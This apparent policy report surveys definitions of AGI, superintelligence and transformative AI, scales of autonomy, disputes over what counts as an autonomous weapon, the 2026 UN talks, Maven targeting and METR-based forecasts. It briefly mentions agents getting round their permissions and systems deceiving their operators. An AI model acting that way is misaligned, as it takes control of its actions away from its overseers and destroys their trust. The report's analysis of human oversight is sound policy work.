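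Good's definition implies that the machine could design better machines, because it includes design among the things the machine does better than anyone. An intelligence explosion requires a further assumption about how hard each improvement is. Suppose the first redesign takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the last. The total time is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... years, which never exceeds two, so in principle there is no limit to the number of redesigns within two years. If each redesign instead takes 50% longer than the last, the first five take about 13 years, and the machines keep improving but there is no explosion.

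*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow AGI, calls it a strong assumption that this kind of runaway growth would be sustained. Growth in finite systems usually slows long before it becomes infinite, and the report considers it unknown when that would happen for AI research, whose automation has only just begun. Good's machine would also need chips, electricity and time to run experiments, none of which it can produce by thinking. AI companies already use AI to speed up their research, but people still direct that research, so the loop Good described exists only in part.

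The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the definition that most later authors use, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A superintelligence greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest. Bostrom distinguished three forms:

- A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. At a thousand times human speed, it would do a year's thinking in under nine hours.
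- A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds, organised so that together they far outperform any existing mind or organisation across many general fields.
- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, roughly as humans are compared with other animals.

The forms would call for different kinds of monitoring. Speed and numbers both depend on computing power, so a government that tracks large data centres would have some idea of how much of each a company could achieve. Quality could come from a better training method on the same chips, which would not change how the data centre looks from outside.

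Genewein and colleagues set a more demanding standard. Their superintelligence would reliably outperform groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who had ten years to work on a problem, and would take perhaps a tenth of the time. They limit the experts to the technology of 2010 because the human standard would otherwise rise as tools improved, and people with unlimited time and tools could build a superintelligence to do the work. Such a system would still be bound by the laws of physics and the limits of computation, so it would not be all-knowing or all-powerful.

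They also treat intelligence as a continuum, following a measure that Legg and Marcus Hutter published in 2007. In simplified form, an agent's intelligence is the sum of 2^(−K) × V over all tasks a computer could describe, where V is the agent's expected score on a task and K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the task. A task whose description is ten bits longer counts only about a thousandth as much. Nobody can calculate the sum exactly, because no general method finds the shortest program. The sum does not jump at the human level, so people choose where AGI and superintelligence begin to suit their own purposes.

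Since September 2026, the US executive branch has used "Super Intelligence", capitalised, as its name for all AI. In its official documents, the term may therefore refer to narrow AI, such as a spam filter, rather than to superintelligence in this sense.

### Transformative AI

Some researchers define AI by its consequences rather than by comparison with human minds. Sarma and colleagues recount that Holden Karnofsky, then at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI in 2016 as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters often interpret this as a tenfold increase in the rate of economic growth. An increase from 3 to 30 percent a year would shorten the time an economy takes to double from about 23 years to less than three.

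Transformative AI does not have to be AGI. A narrow system that found a very cheap source of energy might qualify, but an AGI would not if it cost more than the workers it could replace or if governments banned it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel observe that a general technology changes society only if it also keeps improving, spreads through the economy and leads people to invent other things around it.

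Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages: the first system with a capability, its widespread use, and the transformation of society. Years or decades may pass between stages. In one large survey, the median date researchers predicted for the full automation of labour was 69 years later than the median date they predicted for machines that outperform humans at every task.

Defining transformative AI by its effects suits a finance ministry that wants to know whether its revenue projections will hold. The definition is less suitable for deciding when preventive rules should take effect, because officials could confirm that AI was transformative only after the change they wanted to prepare for had begun.

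### Three hard cases

Chess engines are easy to classify when breadth and performance are assessed separately. Stockfish plays better than any human but only plays chess, so Morris and colleagues rate it as superhuman narrow AI. Genewein and colleagues exclude AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, from superintelligence because it is also narrow. A chess engine would score close to zero on the tests of Hendrycks and colleagues. Headlines about "superhuman AI" have been accurate for decades, but a government could not have learned anything about general ability from them.

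A model that proves famous theorems but fails at some ordinary work is harder to classify. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI-constructed proof about a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI's own agents still often fail at research tasks of a few hours unless people help them, although people tend to assume that anyone capable of such a proof can also do easier office work. Under the rules of Morris and colleagues, the proof counts as one task among many and cannot make up for weaknesses elsewhere. The mathematics tests of Hendrycks and colleagues stop at calculus, and GPT-5 already had full marks in them, so proving a famous conjecture would not raise its mathematics score. The proof also counts for little under OpenAI's definition, because research mathematics is a tiny part of the economy. It matters most under Hassabis's definition, as evidence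 about the top of the human range, but that definition also covers the bottom of the range.

The last case is a company that runs 10,000 copies of a model, each about as capable as an average office worker. Each copy is AGI by Genewein and colleagues' definition. Together, the copies would beat any single person at work that divides easily, such as searching a large program for security flaws. Genewein and colleagues cite AI runs that found, checked and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand vulnerabilities in Linux, and another that translated 500,000 lines of code between programming languages in under two weeks. The copies are collectively superhuman at these tasks if superhuman means better than any individual. But Bostrom's collective form of superintelligence and Genewein and colleagues' standard both require AI to outperform human organisations.

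Running more copies of a model does not necessarily produce better judgment. The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested kept to their approach despite an AI reviewer's criticism. Burnell and colleagues recommend evaluating a whole system, including its built-in tools, but admit that this resembles calling a person more intelligent for having a calculator. For policy, the whole system is usually the better unit to evaluate because it is what acts in the world. The drawback is that a model could pass a safety test on its own and become dangerous when a customer with enough computing power runs thousands of copies.

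### Has AGI arrived?

Commentators who looked at the same models in 2026 disagreed about whether AI had reached AGI, with views ranging from not yet to already past it. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* (2026) says that OpenAI's Astra meets the consultancy's definition of AGI, published 13 months earlier, as the first of four stages. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* calls AI "impressively general, but not yet AGI". Hassabis said in October 2026 that AGI was still to come. In November, Hammond's *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, described frontier models as "already Super Intelligent by any commonsense definition".

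These answers conflict much less than they seem to. Forrester concedes that current models do not adapt to a user's preferences over months or build up shared context as a colleague would, which resembles the memory problem that kept GPT-5 at 57 percent. Hammond defines Super Intelligence as persistent, goal-directed agents that exceed human experts "along multiple dimensions", whereas Bostrom requires virtually all. Hammond also writes that such agents may soon surpass humans in every domain, so even he does not think they have yet.

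Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the best chatbots were already AGI because they could discuss so many topics and attempt so many tasks. Morris and colleagues cited this argument and replied that breadth must come with good performance, so a model that does mathematics unreliably is not yet general enough. Models have improved enormously since then, but the disagreement over the threshold is much the same.

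No common test covers all the definitions, so placing the frontier models of December 2026 takes some judgment:

| Definition | Requirement | Met in December 2026? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI | One task or a small family of tasks | No | The models do many unrelated tasks |
| Emerging AGI (Morris and colleagues) | At least the level of an unskilled person on most cognitive tasks | Yes | Chatbots already qualified in 2023 |
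| Competent AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks | Arguable | Strong on many tasks, but there is no agreed list, and learning new skills is part of the requirement |
| AGI score (Hendrycks and colleagues) | 100 percent across ten domains | Very probably not | Models still learn little that lasts from working with a user |
| OpenAI's charter | Highly autonomous, and better than humans at most economically valuable work | No | Agents still fail at much ordinary work, and people set their priorities |
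| Legg's minimal AGI | The cognitive things people can typically do | Probably not | Testers could still find ordinary gaps, such as building shared context over months |
| Hassabis's AGI | The full range of human cognitive abilities | No | Famous proofs, but poor judgment in open-ended research |
| Superintelligence (Bostrom) | Far beyond humans in virtually all domains | No | Beyond humans in some domains only |
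| Transformative AI (Karnofsky) | A change as large as the industrial revolution | Not yet | Economic growth has not risen tenfold |

The Competent AGI row is the most contestable. The answer could reasonably be yes if the test is short written tasks, or no if it is a month in a new job. Settling it requires a decision about which tasks to include, whereas more facts about the models would help with some of the other rows.

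Not every dispute about AGI comes from differing definitions. Sarma and colleagues found that people who have similar training, work in the same organisations and look at the same data often still disagree about when AGI will come and how dangerous it will be. Even so, a minister who hears that AGI has arrived should not infer that machines can now do most jobs, because OpenAI's definition implies this but Forrester's does not.

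### One ladder, or many abilities?

Many researchers object to the single scale that the terms narrow, general and super suggest, with human ability somewhere near the middle, because AI's abilities are uneven, or "jagged". The term comes from a 2023 field experiment with management consultants by Dell'Acqua and colleagues. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) recounts that AI substantially improved the consultants' performance on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar.

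People's abilities are also uneven, but in ways that others have learned to expect. If an accountant can prepare a complicated tax return, an employer can assume they will also notice when a client's name changes halfway through a file. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that such assumptions fail badly for AI, because it lacks some of the mental processes that connect human skills, including monitoring one's own work and correcting mistakes. A good result on one task is then weaker evidence about the next than it would be for a person, and a single rating hides the variation between tasks that users need to know about.

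Because AI's abilities are uneven, "human-level AI" is also a misleading name for a stage. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, since existing models already are. On that view, AGI arrives when AI's weakest important abilities reach the human median, and its strongest may by then have been far above it for years. A government that waited for AGI before preparing for superhuman hacking could be very late. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise list "strategically relevant" kinds of AI that may come before or after AGI, including AI that can engineer a pandemic pathogen or run cyberattacks on power grids. Morris and colleagues, who designed the best-known ladder, acknowledge that the order in which abilities appear may matter for safety, and give the example of a system that masters chemical engineering before ethical reasoning.

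Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the objection further in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), calling superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They regard AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and expect its effects to depend mainly on how quickly people adopt it. But a standard like that of Genewein and colleagues, with its tens of thousands of experts and ten years, is at least coherent, although it would be hard to test and systems may never meet it.

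The usual reply to the objection is that planners need only a rough ordering, and the figures from Hendrycks and colleagues give it some support. GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 in all ten domains, so no choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead, although the weights do change the totals. If storing long-term memories counted for 30 percent instead of 10, and the other nine domains shared the remaining 70 equally, GPT-5's score would fall from 57 to 44 percent and GPT-4's from 27 to 21. One pair of models from one company is weak evidence for a general pattern, but it does show that two uneven profiles can have a clear order. Comparing a model with a person is much harder. GPT-5 knew more facts than almost anyone but could not remember yesterday's conversation, so which of the two ranks higher depends entirely on the weights.

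A rough ordering also helps officials decide which problems to prepare for first. Morris and colleagues compare their levels to those for self-driving cars, which gave regulators and manufacturers a common vocabulary before fully self-driving cars were widely available. They expect most risks below the Expert level to come from people misusing AI or making mistakes with it. They expect large-scale job losses to become likely at the Expert level, and the most extreme dangers, such as a system that deceives its operators, to emerge mainly above it.

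The ladder is therefore useful for decisions that depend on many abilities at once. A labour ministry planning ten years of retraining can reasonably assume that AI will become broader and better, without knowing which skill comes next. For a biosecurity agency, which has to watch one specific ability, a model's place on the ladder is a poor substitute for testing whether the model can help someone make a pathogen.

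## Automation and autonomy

Autonomy is the degree to which a system chooses and acts without a person's approval. It depends on how people set the system up, so a test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen doesn't measure it. Policy debates often assume that a more capable system must be more autonomous. This confusion matters most in talks on weapons, where some governments define "autonomous" to include weapons already in service and others define it so that none of those weapons qualify.

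### Automation, autonomy and capability

Automation means having a machine do a task that a person used to do. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of design guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, adds that the machine does this independently. But an automated machine need not make choices. A washing machine runs through a fixed cycle, whereas a self-driving car has to pick a gap in the traffic.

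Capability and autonomy vary independently. A thermostat can only compare two temperatures, but it turns the heating on and off all winter without anyone's approval. When a player uses the superhuman chess engine Stockfish to review a finished game, it only gives advice. A land mine is an extreme case because it detects little except pressure but can kill someone decades after soldiers laid it.

AI could become more capable without acting alone more often, although the two may well go together. Low capability does not make a system safe, since a simple system that acts unchecked can do more harm than a highly capable one that only advises.

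### Four scales

Engineers were ranking automation long before anyone built a language model. According to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), the tradition began with a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for controlling undersea machines from a distance. In its later, widely used form, the levels are roughly these:

1. The person does everything without the computer's help.
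2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto the action, then acts.
7. The computer acts and always informs the person afterwards.
8. The computer acts and informs the person only if asked.
9. The computer acts and informs the person only if its program calls for it.
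10. The computer acts and ignores the person.

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for lawmakers. If the person is distracted or asleep, a level 5 system does nothing, but a level 6 system goes ahead with the action.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) kept the idea of levels but applied it separately to four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. A hospital monitor may measure a patient's pulse with no human help, calculate a risk score for a nurse to interpret, and leave the treatment entirely to the staff. A single level for the whole monitor would not show these differences. Anti-lock brakes automate part of carrying out the action. They release and reapply the brakes faster than any driver could, but the driver still chooses when to stop.

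Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to choose a level of automation for each function by considering how it would affect the human operator. They argued that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". A pilot who goes from flying a plane to watching an autopilot has a new job, which people often do badly because their attention drifts and their skills fade. They said designers should also consider how reliable the machine is and how harmful a wrong action would be.

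The standard for driving, J3016, comes from the engineering society SAE International and has six levels:

- At level 0, the driver does all the sustained driving, perhaps with warnings or emergency braking.
- At level 1, the car controls either steering or speed.
- At level 2, it controls both, but the driver must supervise constantly.
- At level 3, it drives itself in certain conditions, and the driver must take over when asked.
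- At level 4, it also drives itself only in certain conditions, but can bring itself to a safe stop if nobody takes over.
- At level 5, it can drive anywhere a person could.

These levels depend mainly on who is responsible for what. A level 2 car and a level 3 car may look identical on a motorway, but the driver of the level 2 car has to watch the road. A driverless taxi that works only in the mapped districts of one city is at level 4, however well it drives there. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) adapts the same numbering to AI agents in general. Its level 3 agent works alone in some conditions and can decide when to return control to a person.

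Morris and colleagues rank autonomy by the role AI plays, from no AI at level 0 through tool, consultant, collaborator and expert to agent. A consultant does substantial work, but only when a person calls on it. A collaborator shares the work as an equal, an expert leads it with some human guidance, and an agent in their sense is fully autonomous. Morris and colleagues expect higher levels of autonomy to become possible as general capabilities improve, as *Defining AI Agents* notes. But people may still prefer to use a very capable system as a tool.

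Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, instead rank agents by the user's remaining role. At level 1 the user is an operator, who directs everything the agent does. At level 2 the user is a collaborator, who plans and works alongside the agent and can take over at any point. At level 3 the agent leads but consults the user for expertise and preferences. At level 4 the user is an approver, whom the agent involves only when it fails, meets a high-risk situation or needs permission. At level 5 the user is an observer, who can read the agent's activity logs but can intervene only by pressing an emergency off switch.

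The vocabulary the two scales share can mislead anyone drafting a rule. Morris and colleagues call the AI a consultant when a person leads and asks it for help, while Feng and colleagues call the user a consultant when the agent leads and asks the user for help. A regulation that allowed AI "up to consultant level" would therefore mean different things on the two scales.

The term "full autonomy" is just as unreliable. *Defining AI Agents* describes a scale on which a system with restricted autonomy does a single automated task, one with partial autonomy does a range of them, and one with full autonomy does all tasks without oversight. No agent in operation has reached the top of that scale. Yet Feng and colleagues put two existing systems at the top of theirs: Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft, and The AI Scientist, which writes research papers. Their scale measures only whether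 the user can intervene in a task, while the scale in *Defining AI Agents* also measures how many tasks the system can do. Combining these two criteria makes it hard to classify a narrow system that nobody supervises, such as a land mine.

### A coding agent on each scale

Suppose a software company asks an AI agent to repair a fault in its payment program. The agent reads the code and the error logs, finds the fault, edits a private copy of the code and runs the tests. It asks an engineer for help if it gets stuck and for approval before it publishes the repair. The company later lets the same agent work at night, without needing approval for its repairs and with nobody on call.

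| Scale | By day, with an engineer's approval | By night, unattended |
|---|---|---|
| Parasuraman and colleagues | High for gathering and analysing information; level 5 for publishing the repair | Unchanged for information; level 7 or above for publishing |
| SAE J3016, by analogy | Level 3: works alone in set conditions, with a person ready to take over | Level 4, but only if it can safely undo its own failed repairs |
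| Morris and colleagues | Level 4: AI as an expert | Level 5: AI as an agent |
| Feng and colleagues | Level 4: user as an approver | Level 5: user as an observer |

These placings take some judgment, though Feng and colleagues put two real coding agents, SWE Agent and Devin, at level 4. The driving scale fits least well because it was written for one activity, but it shows a danger that the others don't. If the agent can't undo a failed repair, the company is running a level 3 system without the person it relies on. The model is the same by day and by night, so a test of its coding ability would give the same result.

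### Autonomy as a choice of deployment

People determine how autonomous a system is by choosing what it is permitted to do, which actions need approval, when and where it can operate, and how it can be stopped. For example, a hospital can use a model to flag suspicious scans for a radiologist, or let the same model clear normal scans without a radiologist. A regulator could forbid the second use without knowing how accurate future models will be.

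This makes autonomy unusually useful for policy on AI that doesn't exist yet. A rule that a person must approve every payment above a certain sum applies to both a simple program and a superintelligence, and doesn't need a new test for each new model. Organisations can also match their precautions to the level of autonomy. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* uses the five user roles to sort a company's own agents by risk, with stricter controls at higher levels.

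Capability still affects how well such a rule works. Suppose an agent asks for 200 approvals a day and one request in 1,000 is wrong. The approver will see about one mistake a week, and will probably have stopped reading carefully before it arrives. Feng and colleagues list preventing disengaged users and "meaningless approvals" as an open problem for level 4 agents. Better models make the problem worse, because their mistakes are rarer and harder to spot. A more capable agent may also be better at getting round its permissions, so a limit that exists only in its instructions is much weaker than one it is technically unable to cross.

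Keeping a person involved can also be a serious disadvantage, especially in war. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the think tank CSIS, describes drone strikes in Ukraine that need three to six people per drone. Most drones also depend on a continuous link to their operator, which the enemy can jam. An army that lets its drones finish an attack alone needs fewer people and loses fewer drones, so it has a strong reason to choose more autonomy once the technology allows it.

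The US military's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 was about what the military could let AI models do unsupervised, regardless of their capabilities. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in January, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon took coercive action against the company. Whether such limits last depends on who can change them, which is one reason to put them in law rather than in a contract.

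### Which weapons count as autonomous

The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, noted in March that countries in international talks have not agreed on a definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. The American, British and Chinese definitions differ widely on which weapons qualify.

The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "select and engage targets" by itself after an operator has switched it on. This includes a weapon that an operator supervises and can override, as long as it can attack without the operator's input. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

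This distinction depends largely on the meaning of "specific". A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. If a pilot fires a missile at a formation they have seen, the missile is semi-autonomous even if it steers itself for the last few kilometres. The same missile would be autonomous if the pilot instead sent it to find and destroy any tank of a certain model.

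The US definition of an autonomous weapon doesn't depend on how intelligent the weapon is, so it covers a good deal of old equipment. The U.S. Department of Defense deals with this through exemptions. In general, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve it again before the forces use it. Supervised systems are exempt from this review if they defend ships, bases or vehicles with people on board by shooting at incoming missiles and other objects. The department's directive does not cover cyber weapons or mines. The deputy secretary can waive the review in urgent cases, but since the defence act for 2026 the department must inform Congress within 30 days (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*).

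The directive also does not require a person to approve each shot. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Kelley Sayler, a Congressional Research Service analyst cited by Basumallik and colleagues, explains that this does not mean manual control. A person may assess the situation and decide to deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously.

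The UK Ministry of Defence defined autonomy much more strictly in a 2011 doctrine note on unmanned aircraft. An autonomous system had to be able to understand higher-level intent and direction. It would use this understanding, and its perception of its environment, to choose a course of action that would bring about a desired result, without depending on human oversight. A system that followed pre-set rules, and therefore had predictable output, was only automated. Under this definition, the ministry could say that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any.

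China's approach appears in a working paper that it submitted in 2022 to talks under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with separate protocols on mines, blinding lasers and other weapons. The paper divides autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon has all of these characteristics:

- It is powerful enough to be lethal.
- No person intervenes in it or controls it at any point in its task.
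- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of conditions, circumstances or targets.
- It learns by itself and extends its abilities beyond what people expected.

Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous, but they remain under human control and people can suspend them at any time.

Applied to the same weapons, the definitions give very different results:

| Weapon | US directive (2023) | UK note (2011) | China's "unacceptable" class (2022) |
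|---|---|---|---|
| Missile that homes in on an aircraft chosen by the pilot | Semi-autonomous | Automated | Outside |
| Ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles, with a supervisor | Autonomous, but exempt from senior review | Automated | Outside |
| Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles until it detects a radar, then attacks it | Autonomous; needs senior review | Automated | Outside |
| Software that recommends targets for an officer to approve | Not an autonomous weapon | Not autonomous | Outside |
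| Imagined weapon that learns new tasks in the field and cannot be recalled | Autonomous; needs senior review | Autonomous if it understands the purpose of its orders | Inside only if it also kills indiscriminately |

Harpy has been in service since the 1990s, so under the US definition autonomous weapons have existed for decades. Under the British and Chinese definitions, they are still an anticipated capability.

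### The argument over demanding definitions

Critics object that a demanding definition exempts every weapon already in service. A government can support a ban on autonomous weapons as Britain or China has defined them and continue to develop weapons that find and attack targets by themselves. A House of Lords committee on AI said in 2018 that the British definition differed from those of most other governments and should be brought into line with them. A treaty limited to weapons that meet all the Chinese criteria would also have little effect, because the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate weapons and hardly any commander would want a weapon that nobody could stop.

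Defenders of a narrow definition reply that a broad one includes weapons that few people want to ban. Missiles can approach a ship too fast for a sailor to assess each one, and a gun that fires at them automatically saves lives. States that own such guns will not sign a treaty that treats them as killer robots. A weapon that nobody has yet may also be easier to ban, because no army has invested in it. States agreed in 1995 to ban blinding laser weapons under the CCW, before armies had adopted them widely.

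This is a good argument against a broad ban but a weak one against a broad definition. Directive 3000.09 classes the ship's gun as autonomous and then exempts it from review. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has taken a similar approach since 2021. It defines autonomous weapons broadly but wants to ban only those that have unpredictable effects or target people, and to regulate the rest. If a government keeps the definition and the prohibition separate, it can admit that a weapon is autonomous without giving it up. China's paper has a second class for weapons it considers acceptable, but few weapons are ever likely to leave that class.

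Definitions also explain why informed people disagree about whether autonomous weapons exist. The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* calls them "already a reality", meaning weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* reports that the UN secretary-general and the ICRC's president made the same point in a joint statement in August 2026. But CSIS found that nobody had yet fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", by which Bondar and Mande meant a drone that takes a goal, plans its own route, navigates without satellite signals, finds the target and chooses how to strike it. They thought Russia had come closest with a drone called the V2U. Both claims can be true, because a weapon that only has to detect a radar and dive at it meets the ICRC's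 definition but falls far short of the CSIS one.

Some governments have since moved from defining autonomous weapons to describing the human role in their use. The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports that British forces now work to a standard of "appropriate human oversight", and that 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in September 2025. This approach avoids the question of how intelligent a machine must be to count as "autonomous", but "appropriate" and "meaningful" are hardly more precise terms.

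In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year to keep up with AI. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued for tightening the existing terms, which people routinely confuse with each other. Bondar and Mande, writing for CSIS, wanted a larger change. They argued that the directive's wording could already apply to software, but that officials read it as a rule about drones and munitions. They proposed stating explicitly that an autonomous weapon can be either a munition or the software that commands it.

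### The UN talks after November 2026

The CCW's 128 member states ended their seventh review conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States and Russia were among the military powers that opposed one. The CCW decides by consensus, so their opposition was enough to block the mandate. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover such weapons.

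Delegates agreed to have a group of government experts draft an international instrument on autonomous weapons during 2027 and 2028. The experts will write it without knowing whether it will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, because delegates postponed that decision until the drafting is complete. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had led the push for a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 states that supported such an instrument or were open to negotiating one.

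The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate, and Stop Killer Robots said the compromise would delay a ban on weapons that target people. The Swiss have a point, because there will now be a text to argue about. But any single member, including any that opposed a binding treaty in Geneva, can still block its adoption in 2028.

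### What the United States and China said

Presidents Trump and Xi had met in Shenzhen two days before the Geneva conference ended. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports the interview, in which he used the term "SI", the administration's name for all AI. The agreement therefore concerns existing targeting software as well as any future superintelligence.

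Bessent gave two very different descriptions of the agreement. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that the technology makes, which would mean that a person takes part in every decision to strike. He then said that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement, which would mean that a president could order an air campaign and leave its thousands of strikes to machines.

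China's published account was more general, saying that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026). Voice of America, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026), found no agreement on military decisions in any written statement released after the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. In 2024, President Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding is broader, but it is harder to tell what would violate it.

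### Maven and the human decision

Under Bessent's wording, a person need only be involved. The Maven Smart System, targeting software supplied by Palantir, shows how little that may guarantee. The US military built Maven to combine intelligence and help select targets, and CSIS reports that the Pentagon made it a permanent, formally funded programme in March 2026.

US forces used Palantir's Maven software in the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its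 software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Ten officers working without a break would have had about 14 minutes for each. The checks may not have been hasty, because armed forces prepare many targets before a war begins, and more people may have shared the work. Even so, one learns very little from being told that "a human makes the final decision" without also knowing how long that person had, what they could see and how often they said no.

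More time to review the recommendation might not have helped at Minab. An officer who checks a recommendation against the same outdated record that produced it will probably approve the mistake, however long they look. A real check requires a separate source of information, such as a recent photograph, and the authority to stop the strike. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, outsiders can't say whether the officers at Minab had either.

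None of the definitions of an autonomous weapon covers software used in this way. If Maven recommends a target and an officer approves it, the arrangement reaches at most level 5 on the ten-level scale, and under Directive 3000.09 the officer has selected the target. The change that CSIS proposed would not cover this use either, since Bondar and Mande would include targeting software only once it can select and engage targets without an operator. A complete ban on autonomous weapons could therefore leave Maven's reported use in Iran unaffected.

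Some members of Congress have proposed rules that would apply whether or not a weapon is autonomous. The *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act*, a U.S. House of Representatives bill from July 2026, covers "artificial intelligence-enabled" weapons as well as autonomous ones and would subject both to human command responsibility. Basumallik and colleagues report that the House's draft of the defence act for 2027 would similarly require procedures to identify the commanders or operators responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force by such systems. After a strike like the one on Minab, investigators would then at least know who had approved it and could ask what they had seen beforehand.

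## Forecasts of future capability

A forecast of AI capability is only as credible as the evidence and reasoning behind it. Someone who expects AI to complete month-long projects by 2028 may have extended a trend, polled researchers, collected probabilities from experienced forecasters, or reasoned from how AI research works. Government planners often write several scenarios instead, without saying how likely each one is.

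### Extending a trend

Many forecasts start from METR's time horizon, which stood at 27 hours for the best public models in November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues reported that it was doubling about every 3.6 months. If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, it will be 27 × 2^(t/d) hours after t months, where d is the doubling time in months. After a year, it would reach about 270 hours with a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 89 hours with a doubling time of seven months.

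Seven months is close to the long-run rate. METR (2026), revising its tests in January, put the doubling time at about 196 days (six and a half months) over the whole period since 2019, and at about 131 days since 2023. The choice of rate matters more the further ahead one looks:

| Doubling time | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | About 270 hours (seven working weeks) | About 2,740 hours (16 months of full-time work) |
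| 131 days | About 190 hours (under five weeks) | About 1,280 hours (seven months) |
| 7 months | About 89 hours (just over two weeks) | About 290 hours (seven weeks) |

The rate also depends on the tasks used to measure it. With METR's earlier, smaller set, the estimated doubling time since 2023 was 165 days instead of 131.

An error in the starting point shifts the forecast much less than an error in the rate. If errors in the human timings put the horizons off by the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler considered, the date for any given horizon would move by 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months at the 3.6-month rate. If the true doubling time is seven months, the 270-hour horizon would arrive almost a year later than the faster rate implies. ErnestScribbler also notes that the people METR timed on harder tasks may have been more skilled, which could bias the rate itself.

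A 270-hour horizon would mean that AI could complete, half the time, a software project that takes a skilled person new to the project seven weeks and cannot easily be divided. METR does not add up the hours of separable tasks, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks. The figure also would not apply to seven weeks of a lawyer's work. METR has found similar exponential growth in time horizons in other fields, but from very different starting points.

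Several things could slow the trend. Developers might be unable to keep increasing their spending on chips and electricity as fast as before. They might also exhaust gains that are available only once. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) attributes some of the recent acceleration to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful answers. A company that already devotes much of its computing power to this cannot make the same shift again. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning also works less well when success takes a long time to confirm. A developer may wait months to learn whether a research project was worth starting. Governments or companies could also slow development deliberately. The trend could instead accelerate if AI speeds up its own development.

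A slowdown would be hard to predict from past data. METR fits an exponential curve because it has seen no sign of growth levelling off, but an S-shaped curve looks almost the same in its early part. METR cannot estimate where such a curve would flatten, because tiny differences in the data would greatly change the estimate.

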